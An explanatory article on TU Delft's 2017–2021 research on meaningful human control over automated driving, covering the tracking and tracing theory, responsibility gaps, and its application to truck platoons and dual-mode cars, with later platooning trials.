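# The Delft research programme on meaningful human control over automated driving, 2017–2021

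## The project and the theory of control it started from

Researchers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands have studied meaningful human control over automated driving, or how people can stay in control of vehicles they no longer steer and answerable for what those vehicles do. Most of the work comes from one project, which ran from 2017 to 2021 with funding from the Dutch research council NWO and brought together philosophers, traffic engineers and psychologists. Meaningful human control (MHC) is a relation between people and an automated system that keeps people morally responsible for what the system does, even when nobody is operating it directly. The Delft researchers started from a philosophical theory of that relation and tried to turn it into methods for analysing real vehicles.

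In a conventional car, the driver is clearly in control: they steer, brake and accelerate, and after an accident the police and the courts look to them first. The project uses the term "automated driving system" (ADS) broadly, for any hardware and software that takes over some or all of these tasks. The more the system takes over, the more depends on people outside the car, who include the engineers who designed it, the authority that approved it for the road, and sometimes a supervisor in a control room.

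### The white paper of 2016

The research grew out of a white paper on the ethics of automated driving, which Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch road authority, commissioned from TU Delft as a basis for discussion. In *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, the philosopher Santoni de Sio (2016) proposed meaningful human control (MHC) as the principle on which policy should rest. He had presented some of his ideas on 15 March 2016 at a colloquium in Delft, which the Dutch Automated Vehicle Initiative (DAVI) organised at Connekt, a Dutch transport network. Connekt's press release of October 2016, *Results DAVI-colloquia Ethics*, describes a series of seminars with experts from the car industry, infrastructure policy and management, law and insurance.

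Much of the public debate at the time concerned crash dilemmas, such as whether a car that cannot avoid a collision should hit an old person or a young one. Santoni de Sio thought this a poor place to start, because the dilemmas assume one distant future, with fully autonomous cars in mixed traffic and a single person free to decide how to program them, and focus on one controversial choice among many. He wanted to ask questions earlier, while the designs were still open. He followed two related approaches in the ethics of technology, Responsible Innovation and Value-Sensitive Design, in which moral values are requirements that engineers and lawmakers have to design for from the start.

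He took the concept of MHC from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. He acknowledged that cars are not built to kill but may do so by accident, and he thought two objections to autonomous weapons also applied to cars. The first is that it may be wrong in itself to give a machine full control over a potentially lethal activity, at least while the machine cannot reproduce the subtler aspects of human moral thinking. The second is that there may be nobody responsible when the machine does harm.

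The weapons debate had also helped clarify what does not count as meaningful control. A person can be "in the loop" and still lack control, for instance if the job is to press a button whenever a light goes on. Even someone with real influence over the outcome may lack the ability or motivation to use it well. Criminal law also usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so if a government simply designates someone as responsible, the designation may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

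Control can also be indirect. Santoni de Sio referred to the philosopher Andy Clark's notion of "ecological control", in which a person governs an activity from the top and leaves most of the details to other mechanisms. On this view, a person may control what an autonomous system does if the system belongs to a larger whole (vehicle, infrastructure, legal and social institutions) whose overall behaviour follows that person's moral and practical reasons.

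With this still rough idea he assessed three forms of automation. Under partial automation, a car drives itself in some conditions and a person drives it in the rest. He thought this posed no threat to MHC where the division is clear. On a well-mapped and well-marked motorway, the system drives and follows the reasons of the vehicle's designer and the road planner. Elsewhere the driver drives, and each side is responsible for its own part. Problems arise when the person and the system share the driving at the same time. Some drivers will trust the system too much and fail to intervene, while others will trust it too little and take over when they shouldn't. Even a driver who is willing to take over may have too little time to regain awareness of the traffic.

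Supervised automation meant pods, small computer-driven vehicles that run at low speed on separate tracks while a supervisor monitors them, possibly remotely. His example was the WEpods then on trial in the Netherlands. He saw an advantage in having trained professionals supervise from a control room, without time pressure or emotional pressure. He cited no evidence for this, and the assumption is generous, because a supervisor handling an emergency is short of time too. He suggested civil aviation, which combines pilots, autopilots and traffic control, as a place to look for workable models. Spreading pods through a city would require substantially redesigning its streets, which he did not regard as a drawback.

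Santoni de Sio did not rule out full automation, but he expected meaningful human control over it to be very difficult. A car that learns to drive on public roads makes its mistakes there, which he compared to bringing medicines to market by trial and error. Such a car may also learn from reckless drivers as well as good ones. If engineers instead make it follow the traffic rules rigidly, it will clash with people who interpret them flexibly. Gestures were another problem. Mary Cummings, a researcher at Duke University, had told the US Senate that autonomous vehicles at the time could not follow a police officer's directions. Connekt overstated Santoni de Sio's conclusion when it announced that human control of a fully automated system was not yet possible. He had left open how long technology and society would need to achieve it.

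While Santoni de Sio was writing, the first fatal accident of this kind occurred. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S struck and passed beneath a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, and its driver died. Data from the car showed the driver was using its adaptive cruise control and automatic lane keeping. The investigation was still open, and Santoni de Sio declined to say who or what was at fault. For his argument, it mattered whether designers and policymakers could have prevented the crash, through a better car or a better combination of car, road, regulations and driver behaviour. It made little difference whether a technical defect or improper use had caused it. He wrote that the accident confirmed the soundness of his approach. That claims too much for a single crash with unknown causes, though the circumstances do fit the hazard of shared driving he had described.

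He therefore recommended that the Netherlands introduce automation gradually, beginning with partial and supervised forms, and keep it under meaningful human control to prevent new kinds of accident and gaps in responsibility. He wanted the country to set up testing zones modelled on those in Fukuoka, Osaka and other Japanese cities, because developers need trials among real people in a real city but must not expose those people to unproven technology. The zones would also give insurers and lawmakers the data they lacked for setting premiums and standards of care.

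He saw a dilemma over liability. If victims have to prove fault, some will go without compensation, but if manufacturers have to pay regardless of fault, they may stop innovating. One way out he discussed was a "digital peculium", an insurance-backed fund for damage that nobody caused by negligence. It is named after the limited sum with which a Roman slave could trade on his master's behalf. He also asked that automated vehicles respect privacy, be accessible to people whom transport now serves badly, and not penalise vulnerable road users. A policy that saved many motorists but led to somewhat more pedestrian deaths might still be objectionable, even if it lowered the total number of deaths.

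### The NWO project

NWO then funded the project under the number MVI.16.044. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022), the team's own synthesis of its results, dates the project from 2017 to 2021 and reports that NWO financed it in part, without giving a sum. TU Delft's *Meaningful Human Control over automated driving systems* names six researchers. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci were philosophers at the Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management. Bart van Arem and Simeon Calvert, both traffic engineers, and Marjan Hagenzieker and Daniël Heikoop, both specialists in driver behaviour, belonged to the Faculty of Civil Engineering and Geosciences. Hagenzieker, a professor of road safety, also advised SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research.

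The work had three strands. The philosophers aimed to define meaningful human control over an automated driving system and relate it to moral and legal responsibility. The behavioural researchers studied how automation affects people's abilities and motivation, and which abilities people would need to keep a system under meaningful human control. The traffic engineers studied how to achieve this control where people and machines interact in traffic, preferably without making the road system less efficient.

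TU Delft announced three use cases on which the team would assess the theory:

- dual-mode vehicles in mixed traffic, that is, cars that either a person or the software can drive;
- pods, which the team in 2022 still counted, as remotely supervised automation, among the systems to which it should apply its framework;
- truck platoons, in which several trucks drive close behind one another with automated control of their spacing.

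The choice makes sense because the people who might be in control are in a different place in each case. The working hypothesis, as TU Delft put it, was that more automation does not necessarily entail less human control.

The project had outside partners from the start. SWOV's notice of two postdoctoral vacancies, *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, lists Rijkswaterstaat, the Ministry of Infrastructure and the Environment, the vehicle authority RDW and the driver-licensing body CBR. The commercial partners it lists are Toyota, DAF Trucks, the transport operator Transdev, the engineering consultancy Royal HaskoningDHV and a law firm. TU Delft's *Who is in control of self-driving cars?* (2019) omits Toyota, DAF and the ministry from its list and adds the insurers Achmea and Nationale-Nederlanden, the motorists' association ANWB and Connekt. This later list includes no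 vehicle manufacturer, although the 2022 synthesis thanks car manufacturers for their collaboration.

Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, promised each kind of partner something different: manufacturers and road operators would get design conclusions, policymakers material for regulation, lawyers and insurers ideas for liability and insurance schemes, and licensing bodies data for new procedures. TU Delft's *Dissemination* records later contact with partners, through presentations for Royal HaskoningDHV and the RDW in 2018 and at a CBR event in 2019. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues also planned to test their framework in empirical research and with prototype vehicles. But most applications of it, as Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge, remained desk research and simulation, and the pandemic limited the driving-simulator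 experiments.

### Levels of automation and gaps in responsibility

The team used the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, to describe vehicles. It runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation everywhere). Up to level 2, the person in the driver's seat is still driving and has to supervise the system constantly, even while it steers and brakes. At level 3 the system drives, but the person must take over when the system signals them to. At level 4 the system does not depend on the person taking over, as long as it stays within its operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, for which its makers designed the system. A car that drives itself only on motorways in dry weather has a narrow ODD. SAE reserves the term "automated driving system" for level 3 and above, but the Delft researchers also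 applied it to partial automation.

The scale divides tasks between person and machine but does not settle who is responsible for the result. In the white paper, Santoni de Sio classed two cars as "partial automation" although their drivers would have very different responsibilities to the public. One was the Tesla, whose driver had to keep watching, and the other was a future dual-mode car whose automated mode would handle even emergencies itself.

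A responsibility gap is a situation in which an automated system causes harm and responsibility is hard or impossible to assign to any person. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 with learning machines in mind. To blame people fairly, he argued, one has to show that they could predict and control what happened, and a machine that goes on learning undermines both. Later writers traced such gaps to the opacity and complexity of AI systems more generally. In a paper of 2021, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues adopt as the project's view, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished four kinds of gap. An automated car that runs down a pedestrian can illustrate all of them:

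| Gap in | What is missing | In the case of the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | a person who deserves blame | nobody could have foreseen what the software did |
| Moral accountability | people who can understand and explain the behaviour of a system of which they are part | neither driver nor engineer can tell the family why the car did not stop |
| Public accountability | officials who can explain to a relevant forum a system for which they are responsible | the authority that approved the car cannot account for it to parliament |
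| Active responsibility | people able to meet their obligations concerning the system | those who should have prevented the crash could not, or did not know that it was up to them |

Active responsibility concerns the time before an accident. It matters for safety because people who do not see a danger as theirs to prevent are less likely to prevent it. The distinction also explains why the two authors distrusted single remedies. Software that can explain its decisions may help with accountability but do nothing for a driver who cannot react in time. Legal personhood for machines might settle who pays but leave the other gaps open.

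Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, and later Daniel Tigard, have disputed that AI creates responsibility gaps that are real, relevant or new. The Delft team disagreed. If the sceptics are right about blame, the argument from safety still stands, but it rests on the empirical assumption that clearer responsibility makes roads safer. In 2022 the team listed this connection as a subject for further research.

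### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed the theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which is mainly about weapons and turns to cars at the end. Jeroen van den Hoven, a Delft philosopher of technology, was not one of the project's six members.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from the philosophical debate about free will, which concerns when people control their actions well enough to be responsible for them. Some philosophers believe this control requires the power to escape the causes that act on us. Compatibilists believe people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes, provided they have the right kind of rational control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven preferred compatibilism because a compatibilist need not conclude that responsibility disappears as soon as a person delegates a decision to a machine.

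The project took its model of control from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They argue that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, and if that process is the person's own. An agoraphobe who sees strong reasons to go out and help someone in the street but cannot bring himself to do it fails the first condition. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons very well but fails the second, because the process is not her own. To own it, she would have to see that her decisions affect the world and that others may judge her for them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this second condition and cannot shift the blame for the result to the coin.

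Fischer and Ravizza were describing a process inside one human being. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended it to include the autonomous systems people act through. Such a system is part of how people decide and act, so both requirements apply to the people and the machine together. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition.

Tracking requires that the system's behaviour change with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Reasons are the values, norms, plans and intentions that can motivate and explain what people do. The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a television viewer concludes that Federer has won Wimbledon. He has, but because of rain the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. The viewer's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, yet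 he would have believed the same if Federer had lost, and so he does not know it. Applied to a car and to the proposition P, "there is a cyclist ahead", Nozick's idea gives two conditions:

- if P were false, the car would not register a cyclist;
- if P were true, the car would register a cyclist.

Both have to hold across a range of possible situations, including those that have not occurred, so a good record is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without error, but turned out to be detecting snow in the background. Similarly, in their account of the fatal crash of 2016, the car's software mistook a large white truck for part of the sky.

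Tracking requires a system to register the facts, do what people's reasons call for in light of those facts, and act differently when the reasons change. No machine manages this every time, so the theory requires only a reasonable threshold of reliability, which someone has to set for each purpose.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understand, or be in a position to understand, two things: what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. The term comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea from one person's earlier and later acts to a chain of people. An airline pilot,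 for example, has a duty to check beforehand whether the cockpit systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could not have discovered a flaw, responsibility may trace back to the designers.

At least one person needs to have both kinds of understanding. In the paper's military example, the programmers know the weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Both kinds of understanding exist in the organisation, but no one has both, so there is a responsibility gap. The gap would close if the commanders were better trained, or if the programmers also regarded the weapon's use as their concern.

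The partners simplified the theory for the general public. AMS Institute's *Who is in control of self-driving cars?* defines MHC as having designers, controllers and drivers who are "able and willing to maintain sufficient understanding" of the new systems and to remain accountable for them. This is a fair summary of tracing, but it omits tracking, the more novel half of the theory.

### Hands on the wheel

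Operational control is direct physical command of a vehicle through steering, braking and accelerating. Santoni de Sio and colleagues observe that the Geneva (1949) and Vienna (1968) road traffic conventions rest on a similar notion of an operator who can directly steer the vehicle. Meaningful human control (MHC) is stricter than operational control in one way and looser in another.

Suppose a car's software drives well but does not recognise cyclists. A driver sits in this car on a city street with her hands on the wheel. She could brake at any moment, so she has operational control. After some weeks of uneventful driving, she believes that the car detects cyclists as well as she does. The engineers know about the defect but assume that she will look out for cyclists. When a cyclist appears, the car does not slow down, although everyone concerned would want it to, so tracking fails. Tracing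 also fails, because nobody both knows of the defect and feels answerable for its effects. The car is therefore not under MHC, even though the driver has operational control.

Now the same car runs empty on a lane that is closed to cyclists and pedestrians. The operator knows of the defect, has chosen the lane because of it, and accepts that people will rightly blame her if she has misjudged the risk. Nobody has operational control in the sense of the conventions. Yet the car may well be under MHC, provided that the lane stays closed and the car responds properly to whatever else it meets there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose separate lanes as a way to keep a car with such limited abilities under control. Because the two situations differ in the road and the people but not in the software, the theory leads to recommendations about infrastructure, training and licensing as much as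 about vehicles.

One may object that the operator of the empty car has planned well but has not controlled anything. The team would agree to some extent. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call meaningful human control a control philosophy and distinguish it from a theory of operational control. It specifies how people must relate to whatever keeps the car in its lane from one second to the next, but it does not explain how the lane-keeping is done.

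### Which people, and which reasons

The definition of tracking refers to relevant reasons and relevant people. The word "relevant" matters because almost any working car does what somebody intended, so without a restriction on whose intentions count, nearly every car would satisfy the definition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that nobody can settle this without examining the system, the people around it and the circumstances. They concede that two people who accept the theory may still disagree about the same vehicle because they disagree about which norms it should follow. Their example is whether an automated car should respond only to the written traffic rules, or also to the unwritten conventions among road users, or even to its driver's idiosyncrasies. They would always require the written rules, sometimes require the conventions, and probably leave out the idiosyncrasies.

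The paper's weapons example shows how much depends on whose reasons count. A commander carries out an unlawful attack, knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The paper concludes that the weapon satisfies tracking because it responds to the commander's reasons, bad as they are. Meaningful human control (MHC) does not guarantee good behaviour, but here it makes clear who is guilty. By the same reasoning, a delivery firm that set its automated vans to break the speed limit would have them under MHC. For cars, however, the paper requires compliance with all traffic rules, which makes the public authority's reasons decisive. It gives no general rule for choosing between the user's reasons and the public authority's.

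By 2022, Santoni de Sio and colleagues held that society should decide which people and reasons a system should follow, and that nobody should standardise the answer once and for all. They also leave open whether the people whose reasons the system tracks must be the same people who satisfy tracing, and how much control someone needs before it is fair to hold them responsible. The 2018 theory treated tracking and tracing as necessary conditions for meaningful human control, but the synthesis goes further and says that an automated driving system that satisfies both is under such control, to a greater or lesser degree. For assessing actual cars, the team developed the proximity scale, which lays out the candidate people and reasons for tracking, and the evaluation cascade, which grades what each person understands for tracing.

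## Control over a platoon of trucks

Truck platoons were among the first systems to which the Delft project applied its theory. Trucks in a platoon drive close together to save fuel, because a truck in another's slipstream meets less air resistance. The largest savings require very short gaps.

Platooning also makes it harder to say who is in control, because every truck has a driver but one driver's actions move all the trucks. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues examined this problem in *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (2018), a paper for a traffic-engineering conference. Their study is conceptual and relies on one fictional case and published figures about drivers, not on tests of a platoon.

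### How control passes between drivers and automation

Calvert and colleagues considered systems up to SAE level 2, at which drivers still have to supervise. Every truck has an automated driving system (ADS) that keeps it in its lane and at a set distance from the truck ahead. The lead truck transmits its speed and acceleration by radio, so the trucks behind can brake almost as soon as it does.

To join, a driver approaches the platoon from behind and sends a request. Once the lead driver accepts, the automation takes over steering and speed and closes the gap to the last truck. The new driver can let go of the wheel and pedals but must monitor the system. The automation handles the moment-to-moment driving, and the lead driver makes the wider decisions, such as which exit to take. A following driver may leave at any time, and control then passes back in the reverse order.

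Everyone involved needs to know when these transfers happen. Otherwise they risk mode confusion, which means being mistaken about what the system is currently doing. For example, a driver leaving the platoon might think the automation is still braking when it has already returned control of the pedals to him.

The paper is less clear about the lead driver. In one passage he drives the whole time, while in others the truck may drive itself on simple stretches of motorway and he only has to be ready to intervene. This matters because Calvert and colleagues want him to handle sudden hazards for the whole platoon. If he too is only monitoring, he may also be slow to react, although he can at least see the road.

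### Why a following driver cannot supervise

The paper's example uses a gap of 0.3 seconds, or less than 7 metres at 80 km/h. Calvert and colleagues took the 0.3-second figure from a control-engineering study by Ploeg and his co-authors, *Controller synthesis for string stability of vehicle platoons*, which used a platoon of three passenger cars in its experiments.

Two trucks travelling at speed *v* with a gap of *h* seconds are *v* × *h* metres apart. If both brake equally hard until they stop, but the rear truck starts braking *t* seconds after the front one, it travels *v* × *t* metres further, so the trucks collide if *t* is greater than *h*. With a gap of 0.3 seconds, a driver would have to notice the braking and press the pedal within 0.3 seconds. That is too fast for a person, although a radio link can be fast enough. The truck ahead also blocks almost all of the driver's view of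 the road.

Calvert and colleagues compared the gap with two findings about drivers of automated cars. They wrote that drivers can need more than 30 seconds to prepare to take over and up to 20 seconds to regain full awareness of the situation, though neither figure quite matches the study they cite for it.

They cite Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017) for the 30 seconds. In that study, 26 people in a driving simulator either monitored the automation or read a newspaper. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), these drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. The requests to take over came at intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, which may explain the higher figure. The drivers were under no time pressure, so the results are a better guide to a planned handover before an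 exit than to an emergency.

The 20-second figure comes from Lu, Coster and de Winter's *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017). They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct where the other cars were and how fast they were going. People's memory of the layout stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of speeds was still improving at 20 seconds, so that figure is not an upper limit. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) later gave a figure of about 7 seconds for visually distracted drivers.

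Even with the corrections, the following driver cannot respond in time, because the fastest response in the Southampton simulator took more than six times as long as the gap allows.

Attention is also a problem, because a following driver has little to do or see and knows that someone else is making the decisions. Calvert and colleagues imagine him wondering whether there is any point in paying attention. He also may not know what the lead driver intends. Telling him to supervise therefore gives him a duty without the means to carry it out. They conclude that a following driver should not be responsible for his truck's physical movement while the platoon is travelling.

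### John and the exit for Europort

In the paper's fictional case, John leads a highly automated platoon carrying cargo from Eindhoven to Europort, in the port of Rotterdam. He has had bad experiences with the signposted exit, so he decides to take the next one. He tells nobody because he is afraid of losing face. A few of the drivers behind him notice that the platoon is passing the exit, grab their steering wheels and leave the motorway. The rest notice nothing and follow John, and their trucks get stuck in a provincial town. Mr Bos, the head of the company, fires every driver who failed to arrive on time.

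Bos judges his drivers by operational control, that is, by who could physically steer. Every driver had a working steering wheel, so in his view the drivers who stayed with the platoon are just as much to blame as John.

Meaningful human control (MHC) gives a different result. John satisfies the tracking condition, because he wanted to avoid the exit and the platoon avoided it. He also satisfies the tracing condition, because he knew that his truck set the route for the others and that people would hold him responsible.

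Calvert and colleagues assess the following drivers by distinguishing proximal reasons, such as an immediate intention to steer, from distal reasons, such as the plan to deliver cargo in Rotterdam. A following truck responded to its driver's proximal reasons, because it would turn if he turned the wheel, but not to his distal reasons, because it was designed to take its route from John. None of the trucks malfunctioned.

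Calvert and colleagues say the drivers who took the right exit were lucky rather than in control. Their trucks worked like everyone else's and would have carried them past the exit if they had failed to intervene, so arriving where they wanted to go on one occasion does not establish tracking.

| Driver | Operational control | Tracking | Tracing | MHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | yes | yes, the platoon follows his plan | yes | yes |
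| Drivers who stayed | yes, on Bos's view | of steering, but not of destination | probably | no |
| Drivers who left | yes | of steering, but not of destination | probably | no |

John is now the only driver with meaningful control over the platoon, so he becomes the main candidate for responsibility for the detour. The drivers who stayed are not fully responsible for where their trucks went, partly because the design let only the leader set the route. Calvert and colleagues add that control is only one condition of responsibility and that they do not address the others.

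Bos can still reply that nobody has to take an exit within 0.3 seconds, and that some of his drivers did notice what was happening. They may have been attentive rather than lucky. The better defence of the drivers who didn't notice is that when a system relies on people staying alert with nothing to do, some of them will predictably fail to. That reduces their blame but may not remove it.

The analysis is also limited to the drivers, but it should include Bos, because tracing applies to people like him as well. He ran the company that put the drivers in a platoon, and he evidently did not understand how little a following driver does there.

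### What the paper recommends

Calvert and colleagues addressed truck makers, software developers and the bodies that license vehicles for the road, but did not give each a separate list. They concluded that, in general, as many relevant reasons as possible should be available to every part of the system, and that each part should respond to as many of those available reasons as possible.

For truck makers, this means building trucks that respond to their own drivers' plans as well as to the steering wheel. One possible design would let the lead driver control a following truck only while his reasons are compatible with those of its driver. If they diverge, the truck would follow its own driver's reasons instead. In John's case, the trucks would have taken the exit for Europort automatically. Calvert and colleagues point out that, paradoxically, more automation can mean more human control.

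Most of the work for software developers is to keep the drivers informed. The lead driver needs to know the condition of the trucks and the state and intentions of the drivers behind him so that he can intervene or warn them in time. Following drivers need to know the status of the platoon, especially before they take back the wheel, and need enough time to regain awareness of the traffic. The paper also favours automation whose behaviour people can inspect and understand.

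The main implication for a licensing body is that having a driver in every truck does not guarantee control. The body would have to check whether each driver has the view, time and information needed for the task the system assigns to them. The paper does not say how much of each is enough, for example by setting a minimum gap or handover time, so an examiner could use it to decide what to ask about but not whether to pass or fail a truck.

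### When the drivers' reasons conflict

The advice to respond to as many reasons as possible is hardest to apply when drivers want different things. Calvert and colleagues' proposal handles John's case well, partly because he was wrong about the exit. If instead an accident had blocked the signposted exit and only John had heard about it, the same design would send the other trucks into the traffic jam, because their drivers would still plan to leave there. Making more reasons available would help, since the other drivers would probably change their plans if they knew what John knows. But John would have to share the information, and in the original story he kept his reasons to himself.

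Speed is a harder case because a platoon can have only one. One following driver may be late and want to go faster, while another wants to save fuel, and better information will not necessarily remove the disagreement. If each truck follows its own driver whenever their reasons differ, the platoon breaks up and loses the benefit of driving close together. A platoon that stays together therefore cannot follow every driver's reasons, and the recommendation does not specify which should take priority.

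Giving priority to the following driver would be dangerous in an emergency. If John swerves to avoid debris, the driver behind him cannot see it and may intend to stay in lane. Calvert and colleagues already want the lead driver to handle sudden hazards, so in effect they use two rules: the following driver has priority on the destination, and the lead driver has priority in an emergency. Both rules are sensible, but neither follows from maximising the number of reasons. They depend on a difficult judgement about whose reasons are relevant to which decision.

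*Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (2026) takes a different approach, for platoons in which automated trucks follow a human driver. It proposes that how much a following truck relies on the leader should depend on how consistently he drives and how well he obeys the rules and adapts to circumstances. This would affect how closely the truck follows and when it intervenes. Such a system could help with a reckless leader, but it would help less in John's case, because he may have been driving well while heading for the wrong exit.

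### Truck platooning since 2018

European truck makers, including DAF, Daimler, Iveco, MAN, Scania and Volvo, went on to develop platooning together in ENSEMBLE, an EU-funded project that ran from June 2018 to March 2022. An early specification allowed gaps as short as 0.8 seconds at 80 km/h, according to a summary by TNO (2019), the Dutch research organisation that coordinated the project. The version the partners eventually built used a gap of about 1.5 seconds. ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, reported that seven trucks of different makes drove together near Barcelona on 23 September 2021.

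ENSEMBLE ended up with two kinds of platooning, and the division between them closely fits the Delft argument. Hoedemaeker explains in *ENabling SafE Multi-Brand Platooning for Europe* that the following driver is responsible for driving when the gap is about 1.5 seconds, but not when it is 0.3 to 1.2 seconds. At the shorter gaps, the lead driver takes the platoon to its destination and makes sure it obeys the traffic rules, while each following truck's own system detects obstacles and avoids collisions. Hoedemaeker does not mention the Delft paper, so the project may have reached this division independently.

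The longer gap undermined the commercial case. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's final report on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, found no fuel saving at gaps of 1.5 seconds or more, because trucks already drive about that close. It found a direct business case for fleet owners only if the following trucks have no drivers. ENSEMBLE specified that version but did not demonstrate it, and European law did not allow it.

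The Netherlands held its own trial between June and September 2022, run by TNO for Rijkswaterstaat. *Final evaluation report on vehicle data* (Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues, 2023) describes 20 days of driving on motorways between Rotterdam and Venlo, with two trucks and gaps of 1.0 to 1.5 seconds in platooning mode. Calvert contributed to an appendix on traffic. There were no safety problems or near misses, but the trial took place in daylight and good weather, with specially trained drivers who steered by hand.

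Several arrangements addressed difficulties that the Delft paper had raised. An operator in the second truck gave the drivers the route over a shared voice channel, so a lead driver could not easily keep a plan to himself as John did. Every two to four minutes, a sound prompted the driver to press the accelerator briefly. If the driver of the second truck did not respond within five seconds, the system switched to ordinary adaptive cruise control and a longer gap. This check can detect a driver who has stopped paying attention, but it does not make anyone fast enough to handle an emergency at a gap of 0.3 seconds.

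The trial also gave the road authority some influence over the platoon. Roadside equipment could send the drivers messages to increase the gap where traffic merged, or to stop platooning before a tunnel. The trucks should have triggered a message on 152 occasions, but Hogema and colleagues counted 84 received and 64 displayed in the logs, which were incomplete. Fuel consumption in the second truck fell as the gap became shorter, but at a gap of 1.5 seconds platooning used 6% more fuel than ordinary adaptive cruise control, because the system kept correcting the truck's speed.

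Elsewhere, some companies are developing platoons with a single driver at the front. In China, Pony.ai received approval in December 2024 to test driverless following trucks on motorways between Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, according to Pakistan Times' *China Tests AI-Powered Truck Convoys With One Driver Leading Multiple Vehicles*. The manufacturer SANY has worked with Pony.ai on a system in which four automated trucks follow the leader, and estimates that it could cut costs per kilometre by about 29%. In the United States, Truck News' *Kratos completes cross-country autonomous platooning deployment* describes a delivery from North Carolina to California by a human-driven truck and an automated follower, which still carried a person to supervise it.

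Much of the American industry is now working on trucks that drive alone. Ohio and Indiana put two platooning trucks on Interstate 70 in April 2025, but the next three trucks in their programme used driver-assistance features such as lane keeping and automatic braking, according to Land Line's *More automated trucks hit I-70* (2026). The software company Aurora already carries freight in Texas with nobody at the wheel. Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* gives a count of more than 500,000 driverless miles by October 2026 and reports a plan to expand from 30 trucks to 200 by the end of that year. Volvo, one of the ENSEMBLE partners, intends to remove the safety drivers from its automated trucks in the United States in early 2027, according to FreightWaves' *Volvo Autonomous Solutions to remove safety drivers in Q1 2027*. Meaningful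 human control over a truck with no driver in the cab would have to come entirely from people elsewhere.

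## Whose reasons a dual-mode car should follow

Drivers in a platoon may want different things, but a single driver's reasons can also conflict. He may want to take his hands off the wheel now and still arrive home safely, in a car that cannot guarantee both. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) studied such conflicts in dual-mode vehicles in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*. Their main example was a Tesla on Autopilot, a level 2 system.

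Earlier Delft writing on the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 had concentrated on tracing, or whether anyone understood both the car and their own responsibility for it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turned to tracking, which requires that a system's behaviour change with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. To design for tracking, engineers need a way to identify the reasons that might count and relate them to one another and to what the car does. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio feared that without such a framework, engineers would choose among reasons arbitrarily.

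### Michon's three levels of driving

They began with a model that traffic engineers already knew. In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided a driver's work into three levels:

- strategic planning, such as choosing a destination and a route;
- tactical manoeuvring, such as overtaking or turning at a junction;
- operational control, such as steering, braking and accelerating.

Each level coordinates and constrains the one below it. The decision to go home limits which turns make sense, and the decision to turn determines how far to move the wheel.

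Mecacci and Santoni de Sio derived from this model the notion that a vehicle is under someone's control to the extent that it responds to that person's plans, manoeuvres or operations. This notion describes partial automation well, since the software takes over the manoeuvres and operations while the driver still makes the plans.

However, they considered it too undemanding. A person who only enters a destination would count as being in control, even without understanding how the car gets there, and the car might do things on the way that the person would never have accepted. Software would also count as a controller whenever the car followed its commands, although only people can bear moral responsibility. Michon's model mostly concerns one driver, so it has no place for a lawmaker or a road designer.

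### What the philosophy of action adds

To fill these gaps, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turned to philosophers who study how reasons explain actions. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished between opening a door intentionally, entering a flat with the intention of stealing, and intending to go to the cinema tonight without having done anything about it yet. An intention can therefore coincide with an act, accompany it or precede it. Anscombe also held that we refer to intentions mainly to make sense of what people do, and that physical explanations are better at identifying causes. This suits the theory of tracking, which concerns whether a car's behaviour makes sense in light of someone's reasons, regardless of who or what turned the wheel.

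Michael Bratman developed the idea by studying plans. Alfred Mele, summarising Bratman, called intentions to act now proximal and intentions to act later distal. Distal intentions usually belong to larger plans, which people use to coordinate their activities over time and with other people. A plan guides behaviour, resists reconsideration to some extent, and gives a person reason to keep other intentions consistent with it. For example, someone who plans to drive home at seven has a reason to refuse a drink at half past six.

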